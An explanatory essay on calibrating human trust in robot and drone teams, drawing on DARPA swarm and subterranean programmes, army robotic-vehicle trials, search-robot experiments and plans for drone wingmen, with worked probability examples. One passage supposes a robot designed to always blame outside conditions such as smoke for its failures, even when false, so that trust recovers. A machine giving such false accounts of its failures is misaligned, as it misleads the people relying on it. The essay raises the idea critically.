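DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) to find out how small infantry units could use swarms of up to 250 drones and ground vehicles in cities. Teams brought their robots to army training sites built to look like towns. The final exercise took place in 2021.

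One person, the swarm commander, directed a team's whole swarm. Adams and colleagues studied this role in a team that used a virtual-reality interface. The commander chose tactics, such as surrounding a building, rather than driving individual robots, and software assigned tasks to the robots. Unlike a soldier meeting the swarm for the first time, the commander belonged to the team that had developed the system and had practised with it.

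Adams and colleagues used sensors worn by the commander to estimate five components of workload, which they combined into an overall figure. The estimates often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots on realistic missions.

That conclusion is about workload and doesn't show that the commander's trust was well calibrated, because nobody can supervise this many robots one by one. Looking at each of 100 robots for three seconds takes five minutes, and by then the first robot may have flown to the other side of the town. The commander has to rely on most of the robots most of the time, whether or not he or she trusts them. The usual estimate of fan-out also means little when a single command moves thirty robots.

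The commander can still decide whether to trust a *tactic*. Suppose software sends ten drones to surround a building, and the tactic works if at least eight arrive. If each drone independently has a 90% chance of arriving, the tactic succeeds about 93% of the time. If that chance falls to 80%, the tactic succeeds only about 68% of the time. Because a modest drop in the drones' reliability can cause a large drop in the tactic's reliability, a commander who knows only the figure for the drones will overtrust the tactic. Briefings should give the commander success rates for tactics, preferably from exercises in similar streets.

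Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports that Thales has begun flight trials of SwarmMaster, which is meant to let drones work together under one operator.

### Underground search with one supervisor

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams of robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. They looked for objects such as backpacks and phones, and for mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team scored a point if it reported an object's position to within five metres. A pit crew could help prepare the robots, but only one human supervisor could see their data and give them commands during a run.

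Supervisors intervened by sending a robot to a part of the course it had missed, taking control of one that was stuck, or giving one a new task. They also looked at images of possible objects and decided which to report. Some of this work could be automated. For instance, the interface in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* included an assistant that helped the supervisor manage the mission.

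The rules made the competition a demanding test of autonomy, but they removed the problem of several people having to agree about the robots. They also made reliance hard to interpret, because each team could submit only a limited number of reports. A supervisor with 20 reports left and ten doubtful images should submit all ten, even if each has only a 10% chance of being right, because unused reports are worth nothing. A supervisor with two reports left should be much more selective. The same person, with the same opinion of the robots, would therefore accept a different share of their finds in each case.

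DARPA knew where the objects were, so the competition offered a rare chance to measure calibration in the field. Supervisors could have entered the probability that each report was correct before submitting it, and the score would have shown within seconds whether it was correct. The competition measured how many objects teams found, but did not measure trust in this way.

Rock blocks radio signals, so a robot that went out of range had to carry on alone until it could reconnect, and the supervisor had to interpret its silence. Suppose 10% of the robots that leave radio range get stuck for good, while the others return after varying times.

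| Time without contact | Share of working robots still out of range | Chance that this robot is stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 16% |
| 20 minutes | 20% | 36% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 69% |

A supervisor who steadily loses confidence in the robot over that half-hour is responding correctly, even though the robot may be working perfectly. To judge this well, the supervisor has to know how long a normal trip takes. Someone who expects working robots to return within ten minutes will give up on them too soon and may send a second robot to look for one that needs no help.

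For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about situation awareness in such teams. Most of the researchers are from CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose team came second in the Subterranean Challenge. They treat the awareness a person needs as changing with the situation. In the example above, the supervisor doesn't need to know where the robot is for the first ten minutes, but after twenty might need its location to decide whether to send help.

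### Soldiers who did the work by hand

The 2020 army exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, combined live-fire gunnery with tactical training, and crews gave their armed robotic vehicles low trust ratings. Operators drove the vehicles remotely or supervised them as they drove themselves, and gunners handled the weapons. Brewer and colleagues measured trust with questionnaires and recorded what the crews said to each other. They report that soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technologies, even with substantial training.

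The soldiers may have undertrusted the machines, or they may have judged immature technology correctly. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing how often each automated function succeeded with how often soldiers succeeded at the same task themselves. Brewer and colleagues do not give this comparison. They report that crews often achieved qualifying scores in gunnery, but the crews worked largely by hand, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the automation would have performed.

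The soldiers probably judged the automation fairly, given the technical problems they described in the after-action reviews. The training may even have helped them recognise these limits. If so, trainers who judged their course by how much soldiers used the automation would have wrongly concluded that the course had failed.

The case for undertrust is strongest for the gunners, who thought the self-driving was poor but had not used it. Their trust could have been too low even if the operators were right about the problems they had seen.

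Soldiers may also have worked by hand because learning something new takes time. Suppose an automatic function slows a crew down by 30 seconds on each of its first ten uses and saves 10 seconds on each use after that. The crew loses 300 seconds at first and needs another 30 uses to get them back. In an exercise with 25 uses, the crew does better by hand, even if it trusts the function completely. Over several years of service, the same crew should learn to use it. Researchers running a field trial that lasts a few weeks can easily mistake this reluctance for distrust.

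A better trial could require every crew to use the automation for part of the exercise and let them choose whether to use it for the rest. The compulsory part would give everyone some experience and researchers a record of how well the automation works. The free part would show whether soldiers relied on it when they should. The army could run the trial first on a range, using no live ammunition.

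Brewer and colleagues also found that crews who performed better spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing. Saying what they saw may have helped these crews keep the same picture of the situation, much as prompt messages helped the drone crews in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues. Alternatively, good crews may simply have had more time to talk properly. The words were related to performance, and they would need to be compared separately with the vehicles' reliability before anyone used them as a sign of calibrated trust.

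### Searching with robots that nobody knows

Emergency teams often form on the spot, with no time for weeks of cross-training. Their members depend on *swift trust*, a provisional trust in teammates before there is any record to judge them by. The idea comes from research on temporary groups, such as film crews, whose members must work together immediately.

In a 2024 experiment on swift trust, Milivojevic and colleagues had people search a room with two rovers they had not worked with before. The robots sometimes stopped responding during the search. The researchers combined trust surveys with interviews and records of communication and performance. Nobody was in danger, but the participants had to move around with physical robots, as a firefighter would.

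Webb and colleagues, whose group also ran the earlier study, report that when a robot failed to help at a critical moment, participants doubted its willingness as well as its abilities. A rover that has lost its connection has no intentions about the mission, so someone who concludes that it doesn't care about the team has the wrong mental model and may distrust it in situations where it would work well. A one-sentence briefing that a silent rover has probably lost its signal might prevent this mistake.

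Swift trust is fragile partly because it rests on little evidence. Suppose a firefighter assumes that a new robot will succeed 80% of the time, and gives this assumption the weight of five observed attempts. If the robot fails on its first attempt, the estimate falls to 67%. If it had first succeeded 20 times in a row, the estimate would have risen to 96%, and one failure would have lowered it only to 92%. The larger drop for the new robot is reasonable because the firefighter has so little information about it.

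Setbacks may also bring out differences between people. In a firefighting game that Webb and colleagues ran in 2025, players' general attitudes to robots did not correlate significantly with their trust before the game. Afterwards, players with more negative personal attitudes reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.38). By then the players had seen the robot refuse to help, and they may have interpreted the refusal in line with what they already thought of robots. The study had 38 players and tested several correlations, so the result needs repeating, but it implies that two members of a new team could draw different lessons from the same failure.

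Repairing trust quickly carries its own risk. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot explained why it had departed from a person's instructions. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. In an emergency, people have little chance to check the explanation, so a designer who wanted trust to recover quickly would be tempted to have the robot always blame outside conditions such as smoke, even when they weren't the cause. A team that had trained with the robot would be better placed to notice when the explanation was false.

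### Pilots and drone wingmen

The US Air Force is preparing to send uncrewed jets, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, into combat alongside fighters. A pilot in a nearby fighter is to direct several of them. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the programme at the start of December 2026. Two designs, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, are in production. The Air Force wants them to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air, and one has already directed an FQ-44 from the cockpit in a test.

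Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December that operators in general already face a "massive cognitive load". He warned that the service could be "drowning people in the data" once it connected everything. He wants the interface to be as easy to use as a phone, which hides complicated electronics behind simple controls.

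A simple interface would reduce pilots' workload but could leave them with a poor understanding of the drones. When a drone turns away from a target, its pilot needs to know whether it has run low on fuel, lost its signal or detected a threat, because each calls for a different response. The display could show only the drone's task and one reason for any change, with the rest available after the flight.

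It is still unclear how many drones each pilot will control. Trevithick notes that past proposals have ranged from three to eight. The number matters because the pilot also has to fly and, as with the inspection robots, several drones may need attention at once. If each drone needs attention 5% of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at the same time for about 26 seconds an hour with three drones and nearly three and a half minutes an hour with eight.

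The services agree that pilots need practice before they can trust the drones, but they emphasise different kinds. Cropsey argued for making mistakes in a virtual environment before putting people at risk. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, has said that simulations and exercises will be key to trust, according to a Defense News summary beside Barrett's *‘It’s not science fiction’* (2026). The Navy argues that its fighter pilots need to gain trust by flying with the drones, according to Trevithick.

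They are probably both right about different parts of the problem. A simulator can show a pilot fifty failures in a week, including some that would destroy a real aircraft. But its designers decide how often the simulated drone fails, and a pilot who learns the wrong rate will trust the real drone too much or too little. Pilots can learn the true rate from real flights, but only slowly and at great expense. The Air Force could use flight test results to keep the simulator up to date, and tell pilots which simulated failures have happened in reality and which are guesses.

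Much of the public discussion treats more trust as the goal. None of these statements gives figures for how often pilots expect the drones to succeed or how often they actually do. According to another source Trevithick links to, the Marine Corps still finds it challenging to keep the drones from hitting the crewed aircraft beside them. Until engineers solve that problem, a wary pilot who keeps some distance may be better calibrated than a confident one.

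The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to hand drones over to one another during a mission. A Navy pilot could then control an Air Force drone for the first time in the middle of a fight and would have to rely on swift trust. The handover message should at least include any faults since take-off. Common software, which the services are developing, would help pilots apply what they know about one drone to another, but it could also give every drone the same fault.

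### What laboratory studies leave out

Even without these complications, studies of teams with several robots are scarce. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed research since 2000 on systems in which one person controls several robots, looking for effects on operators' health and safety as well as on performance. Of the 658 records found, 35 met the review's criteria. Studies with several people are rarer still. The field cases suggest five conditions that such studies would need to include.

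Communication loss can make a working robot look broken. It affected the underground robots and the rovers in the search experiment, and the wingmen will face enemies who try to jam their signals. The students in Patel and colleagues' laboratory study received images slowly, but the next one always came within a few seconds. In a tunnel, a supervisor may wait half an hour and still not know what happened. A field study should therefore ask people what they think a silent robot is doing, and later compare their answers with the robot's log.

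Laboratory sessions are also short, so researchers have to make the robots fail often. If a ground robot fails once every 20 hours, the upper end of the range that Ososky and colleagues cite, a participant in a 40-minute experiment has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 33% for an operator on an eight-hour shift. To show every participant two failures in 40 minutes, experimenters must make the robot fail 60 times as often. Those participants have good reason to keep watching the robot, whereas the operator may stop paying attention after six hours without a failure. Experiments with frequent failures may therefore miss the overtrust that long missions with reliable robots produce.

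Staff turnover slowly erodes a shared mental model. If a third of an inspection team leaves each year, fewer than half of those who attended the first cross-training will remain after two years. New staff learn about the robots from colleagues and pick up their misunderstandings too. Remote work may also increase the number of people who share a robot. Havtil's *Study of advantages and disadvantages of shore based ROV operations*, for the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, lists more flexible staffing among the strengths of new ways of operating underwater vehicles, including from shore. It also finds that moving control rooms ashore changes how people work together and what they know about the situation. An operator who takes over from someone in another town needs a record of the robot's recent problems that doesn't depend on either person's memory.

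When the risk is real, people can rely on a robot less without trusting it less. In the example of the crawler and the drone, if an uncaught error wastes 10,000 minutes instead of 100, the accuracy an inspector should demand rises from 85% to 99.85%. Soldiers beside a live weapon and pilots beside a drone flying at hundreds of kilometres an hour should demand far more of a machine than students playing a game for a few pounds. We could infer little about the two groups' trust from how often they intervene unless we also knew what each stood to lose.

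Finally, **software changes between outings** can make a team's evidence obsolete before it has collected enough. BugWright2 planned three weeks for integrating its robots in its last reporting period, and the combat vehicles were still under development when soldiers tested them. Suppose a team verifies ten of a drone's reports on each mission and the developers update its software after every third mission. The team would never have more than 30 verified reports for the current version. If the drone is right 80% of the time, the margin of error with 30 reports is about 14 percentage points either way. The developers could help by running each new version on the same set of old photographs and telling the team which answers have changed. This would reveal new errors on the plates in those photographs within minutes, but it would not show how the new version flies in a crosswind.
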